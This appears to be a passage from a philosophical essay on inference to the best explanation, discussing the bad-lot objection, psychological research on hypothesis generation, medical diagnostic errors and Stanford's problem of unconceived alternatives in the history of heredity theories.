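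Van Fraassen also never claimed that the truth is always more likely to be off the list, as his defenders pointed out in reply to Psillos. His idea of rationality is permissive, too. Ladyman and colleagues explain that he models it on what he calls English law, which permits everything it doesn't expressly forbid, rather than Prussian law, which forbids everything it doesn't expressly permit. On this view, people may believe anything that reason doesn't compel them to disbelieve, so he needs to show only that IBE doesn't *oblige* anyone to believe the best explanation.

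Iranzo thinks the objection fails for a simpler reason: a merely possible rival doesn't undermine a justified belief. Someone can accept that a better explanation may exist and still think it improbable. Van Fraassen claimed that many equally good explanations exist, but Iranzo finds no adequate reason to believe this. Adding idle details to a theory easily produces a rival with the same observable consequences, but the rival won't explain the evidence as well. Perhaps aliens with much better minds could think of a better explanation, but that vague possibility is no reason to expect one. Iranzo concludes that justification depends on how good an explanation is, not on how many rivals it has beaten. On this view, the woman could believe in the burglar without ruling out explanations she has never heard of.

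Van Fraassen asks believers for a reason to think the truth is on their list, while Iranzo asks doubters for a reason to think it isn't. People often have some evidence either way. Dellsén says the residents would lose their justification if they had a very poor record of thinking of correct explanations, or if someone trustworthy told them that everything they had considered was false. In either case they should stop believing the flatmate explanation, even if they remained certain that it was the best on their list. Similarly, a good record would count in their favour. If a plumber has opened up the walls and found that her first list included the real cause in nine houses out of ten, she has a reason to trust her list in the next house.

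## Where do people's candidate explanations come from, and what do they leave out?

The plumber can check her first list against what she finds behind the plaster. Most people have nothing similar to check theirs against, so whether they should trust their lists depends a good deal on how they come up with them. Philosophers have mostly speculated about how people do this, but psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s, and doctors have searched hospital records for diagnoses their colleagues never thought of.

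### Does the mind reject what it never mentions?

Schurz thinks that people search for explanations differently depending on the sort of explanation they need. In *Patterns of Abduction* (2008), he separates selective abduction, in which someone picks from candidates that their background beliefs already allow, from creative abduction, in which they introduce a new concept. A beachcomber who sees footprints and infers that someone walked there is being selective, because he knows that feet leave prints and can work backwards from the print to a foot. A chemist is being creative if she notices that shiny materials also tend to conduct heat and electricity, and supposes that some unknown feature of their structure produces all three properties.

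If Schurz is right that the beachcomber unconsciously scans the other possible causes and discards the implausible ones, the bad lot objection is much weaker. A candidate missing from someone's list would usually be one they had unconsciously rejected as wildly improbable. The residents' failure to think of a mouse would even be some evidence against a mouse.

Aizawa complained that Schurz has no evidence for this scan, but in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* he also suggests why Schurz believes in it. The beachcomber's inference looks warranted, and on Harman's account, warrant depends on rejecting the alternatives, so it is tempting to suppose that the beachcomber rejected them without noticing.

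Scientists' reactions to a new rival explanation suggest that they often hadn't already rejected it. If someone proposes that a rat found the food in a maze by following a smell, the experimenter may answer that they cleaned the maze between trials. But Aizawa says that scientists sometimes answer that it's a good point and they should run an experiment to check. In that case they hadn't ruled out the smell, consciously or otherwise.

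### Candidates from memory

Psychologists' models of hypothesis generation don't include Schurz's weighing of improbable scenarios. The best known is HyGene, which Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*. It is meant to cover how doctors explain symptoms, auditors trace accounting errors and ordinary people make sense of what they see.

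Suppose a doctor meets a patient with fever and nausea. In the HyGene model, the symptoms activate the doctor's memories of earlier patients, and the more similar the patient, the stronger the activation. The activated memories bring to mind the diseases that went with them. Only a few diseases fit into working memory at once, so a new one gets in only if its activation is strong enough to compete with those already there. After a number of failed attempts to find another, the doctor stops searching. She judges the probability of each disease by comparing its strength with the total strength of the diseases she has in mind.

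Suppose, using invented numbers, that food poisoning has a strength of 6, stomach flu 3 and appendicitis 3. A doctor who has all three in mind gives food poisoning a probability of 6/12, or 0.5. A doctor in a hurry, who thinks of only the first two, gives it 6/9, or 0.67. She doesn't notice the omission, because she never thought of appendicitis. Time pressure and mental load limit how many candidates people keep active, according to the review of memory research in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, and the first candidates people think of influence which evidence they look for next.

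HyGene partly supports Schurz's view, since much of the matching happens outside awareness. But the matching picks out whatever in the reasoner's past resembles the evidence. It doesn't consider sandalled cows and reject them as improbable. When a candidate is missing from the list, we can conclude only that the evidence didn't call it up strongly enough, perhaps because the reasoner has never met a case of it.

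### Candidates by small steps

Memory alone can't be the whole story, because people also think of explanations they have never come across. A patient may have any combination of several diseases, and with only eight diseases there are 256 combinations, most of which a given doctor will never have seen. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) start from this problem in *Where do hypotheses come from?* They propose that people wander through the possibilities in small steps:

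1. Start from a hypothesis. If the question mentions one, start there. Otherwise start from one that was fairly probable before the evidence came in.
2. Think of another hypothesis, usually a similar one.
3. Compare the two by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood. If the new hypothesis scores at least as high, switch to it. If it scores lower, switch with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, and otherwise stay put.
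4. Repeat, and treat the share of steps spent at each hypothesis as its probability.

Written out, with h for the current hypothesis, h′ for the new one and d for the evidence:

probability of switching = min(1, [P(d | h′) × P(h′)] / [P(d | h) × P(h)])

Suppose the residents are considering the flatmate, whose score is 0.004, and the pipes come to mind with a score of 0.001. They switch to the pipes with probability 0.25. If the mouse came to mind instead, with a score of 0.012, they would certainly switch.

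The procedure is a standard statistical method called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It requires only comparisons between two hypotheses at a time, which people make better than absolute judgements, but it produces absolute probabilities. With unlimited steps, these would be the correct posteriors. People take few steps because thinking takes time and effort, so Dasgupta and colleagues regard the resulting errors as a consequence of sensibly saving both.

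In this model, Lipton's two steps alternate, so ranking affects generation. Someone who has reached a good candidate tends to stay there, rejecting most of what comes up next and so producing fewer alternatives. Dasgupta and colleagues add in a footnote that being stuck shows only that the current hypothesis beats its neighbours, since there may always be a far better one that the search never proposes. The residents could stay with the flatmate explanation for this reason, if the only alternatives they consider are pipes and ghosts.

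The model is meant to describe people's behaviour in outline, not necessarily the exact algorithm they follow. Many versions of the algorithm would make the same predictions, so experiments can support the general idea of a short, sticky search without showing that people calculate these ratios.

### The car that would not start

Both models imply that people will be poor at noticing omissions. Psychologists had already found this in the 1970s with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to set out the ways something can go wrong. In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. They asked the students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a minute or more and to divide those delays among the branches that caused them.

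The full tree had six named branches, for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without three of the named branches. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

The 93 students with the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of the delays to "all other problems", 19.5 per cent to the starting system, 14.4 per cent to the ignition and 5.1 per cent to mischief. When those last three branches were missing, "all other problems" should therefore have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14. The researchers also tested garage mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average, giving 13 of them the full tree and 16 a pruned one.

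| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Share "all other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43.2 per cent of the delays, compared with 26.4 per cent for those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start.

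Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what the tree left out, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing probability into "all other problems", while the students moved only 16 per cent. However, the groups of mechanics were very small, and even they left more than half of the missing probability unaccounted for.

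In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for the students' estimates. The students may have trusted the diagram, since it is reasonable to suppose that an expert who draws three branches has chosen the main three. They may have been unsure where some causes belonged, and counted a corroded cable under the battery when the researchers meant it for another branch. The simpler explanation is that the missing causes didn't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the source of the tree seemed, had people list causes, and separately had them sort causes into branches. They concluded that the failure to think of causes is a broad threat to estimates like these, and that ambiguity about the branches adds to it.

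The experiment compares people's estimates with each other, not with records of why cars fail to start, so the full tree could itself lack an important branch without anyone in the study knowing. But the 93 students who saw the starting system named blamed it for a fifth of the delays, so the others clearly didn't leave it out because they thought it unimportant.

### Unpacking "something else"

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such findings in 1994, which they called support theory. Its main idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of possibilities and not to the possibilities themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is then:

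P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the residents ask whether the culprit is the flatmate or something else. The flatmate has a support of 3 and "something else" a support of 1, so they judge the flatmate 75 per cent probable. A visitor then asks whether it was the flatmate or "a mouse, a rat, a neighbour with a key, or something else". The new description covers the same possibilities as "something else", but the named cases make it seem better supported. If its support rises to 6, the flatmate's probability falls to 3/9, or 33 per cent, although the residents have learnt nothing new about the cheese.

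Psychologists call this unpacking. In the original paper on the car experiments, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a related effect, in which people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Other researchers have found biases of this kind in doctors.

Unpacking can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Dasgupta and colleagues asked 59 people online to imagine a friend describing an object in a scene they couldn't see, and to judge how likely the scene was to contain certain other objects. If the friend mentioned a table, some people judged the probability of any other object beginning with C. Others first got typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with a C") or odd ones (a cannon, a cow and a canoe). Each person answered nine such questions, three of each type, with 20 seconds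 for each. Compared with the plain question, typical examples raised the estimates and odd ones lowered them, and both differences were statistically clear.

In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, someone who starts from a cow soon moves to more probable things, many of which don't begin with C, and so underestimates how probable the whole category is. Models in which naming an example can only add to what people have in mind can't explain this underestimate, which Dasgupta and colleagues count as an advantage over earlier accounts. Their model also matched the size of the effects, though they had fitted two of its parameters to these results and those of a second experiment. An older proposal, that odd examples draw attention away from typical ones, predicts an effect in the same direction.

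Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 2004 finding by Paul Windschitl and John Chambers that people rate a favourite explanation as more probable after seeing implausible alternatives. If the visitor had offered "a ghost, a poltergeist or something else", the residents might have become more confident in the flatmate explanation. So a longer list may not be better, and an explanation that people prefer to a dozen weak alternatives may only look better tested.

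Michael Dougherty and Jennifer Hunter found in 2003 that the effect of typical examples shrinks when people have longer to answer. The model predicts this if people use the extra time to think of the examples themselves. Dasgupta and colleagues found only partial support for their own predictions about time pressure and mental load.

### Diagnoses that nobody considered

The experiments with car owners and cheese don't show how often a missing candidate leads to a wrong conclusion in practice. Medicine offers better evidence, since a later test or an autopsy often shows what the right explanation was. Doctors also work roughly as Lipton describes. According to *How expert clinicians intuitively recognize a medical diagnosis*, experienced doctors first list possible diagnoses intuitively, then test them by explicit reasoning.

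The most recent study to look at the two kinds of failure is *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026). Two experienced doctors reviewed, in random order, the records of patients admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022, until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error, meaning a missed opportunity for a correct and timely diagnosis. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15 per cent) had suffered an error, and the error harmed 43 of them.

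The reviewers then classified what had gone wrong, choosing as many factors as applied. In 40 of the 52 patients, doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. In 26, they had put too much weight on another diagnosis. The two groups add up to 66, so at least 14 patients were in both.

Two of the cases show the difference. One patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection and gave antibiotics, but a blood test also made them worry about a clot in the lung. When the patient got worse overnight, they blamed a clot. The patient had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers recorded that the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis.

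The other patient had advanced pancreatic cancer, a fever and a painful abdomen. The doctors considered an infection of the fluid in the abdomen from the start, but ranked it second, behind the cancer itself. A blood test the next day changed their minds, and a sample of the fluid confirmed the infection.

We can use the study to roughly estimate g, the chance of listing the true explanation, and r, the chance of then ranking it first. If doctors had the right diagnosis on their list in time for all but 40 of the 347 patients, g is 307/347, or about 0.88. If we treat the 12 other errors as mistakes in ranking, r is 295/307, or about 0.96. Multiplying them gives 0.85, the chance that the top-ranked diagnosis was right. On these figures, doctors were worse at generating the right diagnosis than at ranking it, but van Fraassen's condition for belief was easily met because the top-ranked diagnosis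 was usually right.

Those values are somewhat doubtful. The 40 include patients whose doctors thought of the right diagnosis late, and some of the other 12 errors may have come from a missing test rather than bad ranking. The reviewers also saw only what doctors had written down. A doctor who considered an infection and dismissed it without noting it would look like one who never thought of it, which would make g seem too low. Knowing how a case ended makes the right diagnosis look more obvious than it was, although the reviewers tried to limit this by reading the records in chronological order. Working independently, the two reviewers both found an error in only 18 cases. They identified most of the other errors by discussing cases on which they had disagreed.

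The overlap between the two kinds of failure fits with what doctors call premature closure, or stopping the search once one diagnosis seems to fit. Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) and found that premature closure was the most common single cause, while lack of knowledge was rare. A doctor who stops early may never consider the right diagnosis, so the failure is partly one of generation, but it happens because the doctor ranks the current favourite so highly. Dasgupta and colleagues build this stickiness into their model.

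Marx and colleagues found that the odds of an error were about twice as high in patients with active cancer, and suggest that doctors may be too quick to attribute new symptoms to the cancer or its treatment. Patients with psychiatric disorders or conditions such as dementia had similarly raised odds, perhaps because it is harder to get a clear history from them.

Sometimes the right diagnosis is missing because doctors don't know enough to consider it. *The discrepancy of antemortem clinical diagnosis and postmortem autopsy diagnosis* compares what doctors thought had caused lung disease in children who died before age five with what autopsies found. It attributes 22 of 62 discrepancies to gaps in knowledge or understanding and another 22 to poor consultation and teamwork. In one case, a newborn girl had severe breathing problems and an opening in her spine or skull that put her at risk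 of sepsis, but her doctors considered neither sepsis nor meningitis. More time to think helps doctors recall diseases they know about, but it does little for a doctor who doesn't know enough about a disease to connect it with the evidence, like Aizawa's beachcomber with radioactive decay.

### Judging one's own list

None of the medical studies asked doctors how complete they thought their lists were, but the psychologist Tom Mehle asked this of people diagnosing cars. In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, he had experts and novices suggest what might be wrong with a car and estimate the probability that the fault was among their suggestions. He reports that both groups had trouble producing complete lists and were overconfident about the lists they had. Mehle worked with Charles Gettys, who with Stan Fisher was among the first to study how people come up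 with hypotheses. Dasgupta and colleagues cite Gettys and Fisher's earlier paper, from 1979, as evidence that people think of only a few hypotheses and that their probability estimates suffer as a result.

Expertise seems to help people think of explanations less than one would expect. *Option generation in decision making*, which is mostly about how people think of things to do, reports that people differ greatly in how many options they come up with. In most of the studies it reviews, expertise didn't account for these differences. A better predictor was general fluency with ideas, which psychologists measure by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. So a mechanic who lists many possible causes of a fault may just be good at coming up with ideas.

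People can be overconfident even when no candidate is missing. Slovic and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. The correct answer was always in front of them, so g was 1. They were right 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Dasgupta and colleagues report that people often reason close to the ideal when they can see all the hypotheses, except in judgements about rare events, and most causes of death are rare in any given year.

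People have some sense of what they have left out. In all three groups that saw pruned fault trees, the share for "all other problems" rose, but by much too little. Koehler and others have also found that people give a lower probability to hypotheses they thought of themselves than other people give to the same hypotheses when presented with them. Dasgupta and colleagues' explanation is that people who think of their own hypotheses come across some of the alternatives as they search. Someone who accepts a ready-made list, like a patient reading a leaflet, has less reason to doubt it and will probably doubt it less.

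How much more probability the residents should give to "something else" depends on how much their list leaves out. In the fault-tree experiments, "all other problems" should have had between two and three and a half times the share that people gave it, but the researchers had removed large branches on purpose. Doubling or tripling the share would make someone with a nearly complete list far too doubtful. The residents can't work out how much is missing by thinking harder about the flatmate, the pipes and the ghost, because "something else" seems improbable to them for the same reason that the mouse isn't on the list. They need information from outside, such as a plumber's record, another person's list or the kind of diagnostic checklist that some hospitals use.

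## How often have scientists lacked the better theory?

The history of science is the nearest thing scientists have to a track record of thinking of the better theory. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that this record is poor. Van Fraassen had pointed out only that the best explanation scientists have thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Stanford claims that past scientists typically had not thought of the better theory, and he infers that today's scientists probably haven't either. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

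*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, also by Stanford, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses mechanics as one illustration. Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to the modern one. Stanford holds that the evidence available at each stage also strongly supported the later theories, which physicists had not rejected but had not yet conceived. When new evidence eventually favoured the next theory, physicists still lacked the one that would follow it.

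### An argument about scientists

An older argument from history, the pessimistic induction, holds that most past theories that worked well turned out to be false, so our own theories are probably false too, however well they work. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, compares this argument with Stanford's. The pessimistic induction generalises from past theories to present theories, whereas Stanford generalises from past scientists to present scientists.

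The difference matters because realists can answer the older argument by saying that modern theories predict far more, and far more exactly, than the theories that failed. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that even if our theories are much better, it is hard to believe that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives than the most imaginative scientists of the past.

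His argument also has a narrower target. It applies only to theories that scientists reach by ruling out every other candidate, and only where they can't be confident of having all the candidates. Magnus gives an example where elimination is safe, a murder in a secluded manor where only five people could be the killer. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it. Stanford is worried about subjects such as the constitution of matter and the remote history of the earth, where scientists can't be confident that their list is complete. He sometimes goes further and doubts virtually all fundamental theories about such things, but Magnus thinks only the cautious version of the argument holds up.

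### Three theories of heredity

Most of the book's evidence comes from three nineteenth-century explanations of why children resemble their parents.

Charles Darwin called his theory of heredity the "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis". He supposed that every cell in the body gives off tiny particles, or gemmules, which circulate, multiply and collect in the eggs or sperm, and later direct the growth of the offspring. Novick and Scholl describe in *Presume It Not* how much this explained. It covered the resemblance between parent and child and the inheritance of changes that the parent acquired during life, which Darwin accepted as a fact. It also explained how amputated limbs could regrow, since gemmules gathered at the wound, and how features of distant ancestors could reappear, since gemmules could lie dormant for generations.

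Darwin took for granted that the parent's features cause the child's, so that something has to travel from the parent's arm to produce the child's arm. He missed the possibility that the two arms have a common cause, the same hereditary material. His belief that acquired changes are inherited probably made this harder to see. If a blacksmith's children inherit the strength he gained by hammering, something from his arm does have to reach his sperm.

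Darwin's cousin Francis Galton did think of a common cause. He liked pangenesis at first, but dropped the idea of circulating particles when his experiments giving rabbits blood transfusions failed. In the 1870s he proposed that a fertilised egg contains a large stock of hereditary elements, which he called the stirp. A few of them develop into the cells of the body, and the rest stay latent and can pass to the next generation. He described a theory of this kind to Darwin, who still didn't recognise it as a serious rival to pangenesis.

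Galton assumed that an active element itself grows into a part of the body, and that its effects don't depend on the elements around it. He therefore missed the possibility that hereditary material directs the building of an organ without turning into it, and that one part of the material can affect what another part does.

The German biologist August Weismann wanted to explain how a single egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin. Zou's *The Germ-Plasm* describes Weismann's 1892 book, in which he called the hereditary substance in the egg and sperm the germ plasm. He argued that it must break up as the embryo grows, so that a future muscle cell ends up with only the elements for muscle, which it then uses up. He missed the possibility that every cell keeps a complete copy and that different cells use different parts of it. Stanford argues that Weismann could not imagine any other way for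 the cells to become different because he thought of the germ plasm as something that a cell uses up.

Weismann's reasoning shows how a scientist who compares explanations carefully can still fail to notice that one is missing. He believed that he had found the only possible explanation.

Each theory also contained something that lasted, such as Galton's common cause. Realists often respond to arguments from history by saying that the parts responsible for a theory's success tend to survive. Stanford answers that people can identify those parts only in hindsight. Biologists in the 1890s had no way to tell which half of Weismann's theory to trust, and we may be no better at judging our own theories.

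### Were the missing theories serious rivals?

Stanford needs to show that Darwin, Galton and Weismann missed a theory that their evidence supported about as well as the one they accepted. Votsis, in a review of Stanford's book, objects that Stanford sets this standard too low. Stanford himself says that there was no evidence either way for some of the missing ideas, so the two theories were equally well supported only in the sense that neither had any support on the disputed point.

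Magnus raises a similar doubt about physics. In 1785 physicists had observed only objects that move slowly compared with light, and Newton's mechanics and special relativity make practically the same predictions about such objects. But a physicist who had somehow heard of relativity could reasonably have dismissed it. We likewise dismiss the idea that we live in a computer simulation, even though certain experiences could convince us of it. Stanford counts a missing theory as serious if a later scientific community accepts it. Magnus replies that how serious a possibility is depends on what people know at the time.

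This objection is a better defense of past scientists' good sense than of their conclusions. If they would have put relativity at the bottom of the list, they failed partly at ranking (r) and not only at generation (g), and their top-ranked theory was false either way. The objection does show that more imagination wouldn't always have helped.

### One scientist or a whole community

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber pointed out that a community can think of ideas that its individual members miss. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) develops this objection to Stanford's argument. Stanford's detailed cases span about 25 years and mainly concern alternatives that Darwin, Galton and Weismann failed to think of. Galton thought of what Darwin had missed, and other biologists soon thought of what Galton and Weismann had missed.

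The strength of the objection depends on how independently scientists search. Suppose each scientist has a 1 in 10 chance of thinking of the true theory. If 20 scientists search independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But if all 20 learnt from the same teachers that hereditary material gets used up, the chance may be hardly better than 1 in 10. Stanford presents some evidence that his subjects' contemporaries had the same blind spots, though much less than he presents about the three men.

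In the book, he replied that the range of serious possibilities seems to have no definite boundary, so even a large community can't expect to consider them all. In Ruhmkorff's view, he conflates two claims. The heredity cases may show that scientists are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, but it doesn't follow that there always are some. Similarly, people being bad at noticing tigers is no reason to think there is probably one nearby.

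### Has science become more conservative?

In 2015 Stanford argued instead that modern scientific communities may be worse than their predecessors at thinking of radically new theories. He attributes this to three historical changes. Before the mid-nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with private means or patrons and could pursue whatever they liked. Once science became a profession, researchers' livelihoods depended on what colleagues thought of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund particular projects that panels of experts had approved in advance. Research then moved into large teams, where junior scientists work on a senior scientist's programme.

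Some of his evidence is experimental. In a 1977 study, referees gave better marks to a manuscript's methods and data when its conclusion matched their presumed views. In a 2000 study, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above equally strong ones of unorthodox treatments. In one survey, two-thirds of applicants agreed that the US National Science Foundation was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research. Stanford also gives figures for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research:

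| | 1980 | Early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of PhD researchers at first main grant | 36 | 42 (2002) |
| Share of competitive awards to researchers under 40 | Over 50% | Under 17% (2003) |

Stanford relies here on Thomas Kuhn's view that young scientists and newcomers to a field are the most likely to overturn its theories.

Godfrey-Smith counted the faster flow of information as one advantage of modern science. Stanford responds with Kevin Zollman's computer models, in which scientists who share more information agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a worse theory. Stanford grants that modern scientific communities are almost certainly better at testing theories. In terms of the two probabilities, he thinks r has risen and g has fallen.

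The evidence that funding discourages risk is fairly good, but it bears only indirectly on g. Older grant-holders might still think of alternatives, and the studies of referees have no nineteenth-century equivalent for comparison. The heredity cases also count against Stanford here. Darwin was a gentleman amateur who didn't depend on grants, and he still couldn't see a common cause when Galton pointed to one. Freedom from institutions is therefore plainly not enough to make scientists see the alternatives. Stanford admits that he finds it hard to weigh the changes he describes against the greater size and diversity of modern science, and that the history of these changes alone would not settle the matter.

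### Growth and better methods

A related reply is that science has grown so much that cases from the nineteenth century are a poor guide. If the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, about 99 per cent of it has come since Weismann's book, and a sample of three theories from before 1893 leaves out nearly all of it. Like Mizrahi, the philosopher Michael Devitt points to steady improvement in scientists' methods.

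Stanford calls people who expect no more great upheavals "catastrophists", because they place all the catastrophes in the past. The calculation gives some reason to side with them, but it treats all scientific work as a search for alternatives. Thousands of people can refine a theory without anyone looking for a replacement. If the main theories of the past 70 years have stayed in place, this could be because they are true or because, as Stanford suspects, few researchers can risk challenging them.

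### Inferences that need no complete list

Novick and Scholl accept that IBE is unreliable in the way Stanford says, but deny that biologists rely on it as much as he supposes. They start with how Darwin's contemporaries received pangenesis. Darwin wrote in a letter that he felt sure the idea would reappear one day, even if it was now "stillborn". But the critic George Henry Lewes, though he admired how many facts the hypothesis brought together, complained that all its elements were inferences. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed the unknowns, beginning with the gemmules themselves. Both wanted evidence, beyond the hypothesis's ability to explain heredity, that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin needed them to do.

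Novick and Scholl trace this demand back to Newton and call it the *vera causa* ("true cause") ideal. They argue that geneticists later met it, for example in Calvin Bridges's work in the 1910s on eye colour in fruit flies. White-eyed mothers and red-eyed fathers normally have white-eyed sons and red-eyed daughters, but a few daughters are white-eyed and a few sons red-eyed. Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so some eggs receive both and others neither. An egg with both could produce a white-eyed daughter with no X from her father, and an egg with neither could produce a red-eyed son whose only X came from his father. Under the microscope, Bridges found the extra chromosome in the exceptional daughters.

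Bridges's hypothesis explained the exceptional flies, and his comparison also ruled out other causes. The exceptional flies had the same parents as the ordinary ones and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, so he could exclude the rest of the egg as the source of the difference without knowing what was in it. Someone who chooses the best explanation from a list can reject only the rivals they have thought of, but a good comparison also excludes any factor that is the same in both groups, even one nobody has thought of.

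Experiments can narrow the range of rival explanations without excluding all of them. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported that an extract from a dangerous strain of pneumonia bacteria could make a harmless strain dangerous, and that the active substance seemed to be DNA. Critics suspected that protein had contaminated the extract. The researchers purified it until it contained at most 0.02 per cent protein, and it still worked. One critic then proposed that DNA only protected the tiny amount of protein that caused the change. Novick and Scholl argue that rivals remained, but scientists now knew where to look for them.

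Biologists gained this security by claiming less. Avery's experiments supported the claim that DNA *can* produce hereditary changes, not that it is responsible for all of heredity. Many biologists later assumed that it was, but recent work suggests that other chemical marks in cells explain some inheritance. Novick and Scholl think that claims about what exists and what it can do are fairly safe from unconceived alternatives, while claims about what is responsible in a given case are more vulnerable. The woman with the broken lock makes the second kind of claim. She knows that burglars exist and can break locks, but she hasn't considered that the police might have broken hers.

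Novick and Scholl's evidence comes from one field, and they say it is only suggestive about the rest of biology. Stanford's challenge remains stronger for subjects, such as the distant past, where nobody can isolate or change the supposed cause.

Muntean (2022; posted online 2025), in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, looks for a defence that would work more widely. Scientists often expect two theories to fit together eventually. If so, evidence about one can exclude rivals to the other, including rivals that nobody has conceived. For example, a theory of heredity now has to agree with what chemists know about molecules, which rules out many hereditary particles that nobody has thought of. The argument gives a reason to think that there are fewer unconceived alternatives than there seem to be, but no way to tell how many remain. It also depends on the evidence about the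 other theory being sound.

### Can the record give a number?

Votsis objects that three theories are too few to support a conclusion about all of science, and that these three explained a lot but predicted little. He allows that nobody can cover all of history in one book. Stanford says he chose biology because he expected the problem to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. That is a reasonable way to choose a test case, but it doesn't let us estimate how often the problem occurs.

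Ruhmkorff identifies a more serious problem than the size of the sample, which is that biologists have since abandoned all three theories. Scientists seem to be better at comparing theories than at thinking of them, so when a theory fails, its replacement will usually be one that nobody had thought of when the failed theory was accepted. Anyone who studies abandoned theories will therefore find unconceived alternatives nearly every time, however good scientists' lists of candidate theories are in general.

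We can learn little from the sample. Suppose, for example, that scientists accepted a theory on each of 100 occasions, that r is 0.9, and that later scientists have discovered all the mistakes.

| | g = 0.7 | g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True theory accepted | 63 | 9 |
| True theory listed but not ranked first | 7 | 1 |
| True theory not on the list | 30 | 90 |
| Share of abandoned theories with a missing rival | 81% | 99% |

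A historian who picks three abandoned theories at random has about a 53 per cent chance of finding a missing rival in all three cases if g is 0.7, and about a 97 per cent chance if g is 0.1. So Stanford's result of three out of three is less than twice as probable if g is 0.1 as it is if g is 0.7. The cases show that g is less than 1 and that able people can be confident when the truth is not on their list, but they can't show how often this happens.

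Stanford could reply that he picked his cases from the history of biology without requiring that the theories be false. Ruhmkorff answers that the cases would then mostly show how often accepted theories have failed, which is the evidence for the older pessimistic induction. Magnus still thinks Stanford has added something, because a shortage of alternatives explains *why* science falls short when it does.

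Counting more cases would not be straightforward either. Magnus mentions that Marc Lange accused the pessimistic induction of a "turnover fallacy". Suppose that nine fields found the truth at once and kept it, while a tenth went through 30 false theories before reaching its present one. Then 30 of the 40 theories ever accepted were false, yet at least nine of the ten current theories are true. A count of missing rivals would mislead in the same way. It is also unclear what counts as failing to conceive a relevant theory. Galton, for example, described the alternative to Darwin, who still didn't grasp it. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that no simple answer makes the induction as strong as it first seems.

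Without a rate for how often scientists have lacked the better theory, much depends on who has to supply the evidence. Park (2019), in *New objections to the problem of unconceived alternatives*, says that pessimists must justify their assumption that scientists probably haven't reached the true theory yet. Ruhmkorff places more of the burden on realists. He thinks history provides no evidence that plausible rivals exist in particular fields today, but that the main challenge for realists is to give evidence that there are none.

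The Swiss hospital study could produce a rough value for g because its reviewers also read the records of patients whose doctors had been right. For theories about remote parts of nature, no later test or autopsy confirms the successes. Historians could come closer by starting with questions that a later instrument or experiment settled, such as which part of the cell carries hereditary differences, and recording which theories scientists had considered beforehand, whether or not the scientists turned out to be right. This would give a rate only for questions that scientists could eventually check, which are probably the easier ones.

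## What makes one explanation rank above another?

Even Stanford, who thinks scientists often lack the right theory, grants that they test theories well once they have them. It is harder to say how they decide which one is best. Harman (1965) mentioned simplicity, plausibility and a few other considerations but did not explain them. In *The Best Explanation* (1978), Thagard called this the main weakness of inference to the best explanation. He proposed three criteria, consilience, simplicity and analogy, and illustrated them with arguments that scientists had used, such as Lavoisier's for oxygen, Darwin's for natural selection and the case for light as a wave. Lipton's longer list of virtues overlaps considerably with Thagard's criteria.

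Suppose a visitor suggests a mouse to the residents with the missing cheese. Their list of explanations now includes the true one, along with the flatmate, the ghost, and a combination in which the pipes make the noises and the flatmate takes the cheese. They only have to rank the mouse above the others.

### The virtues one at a time

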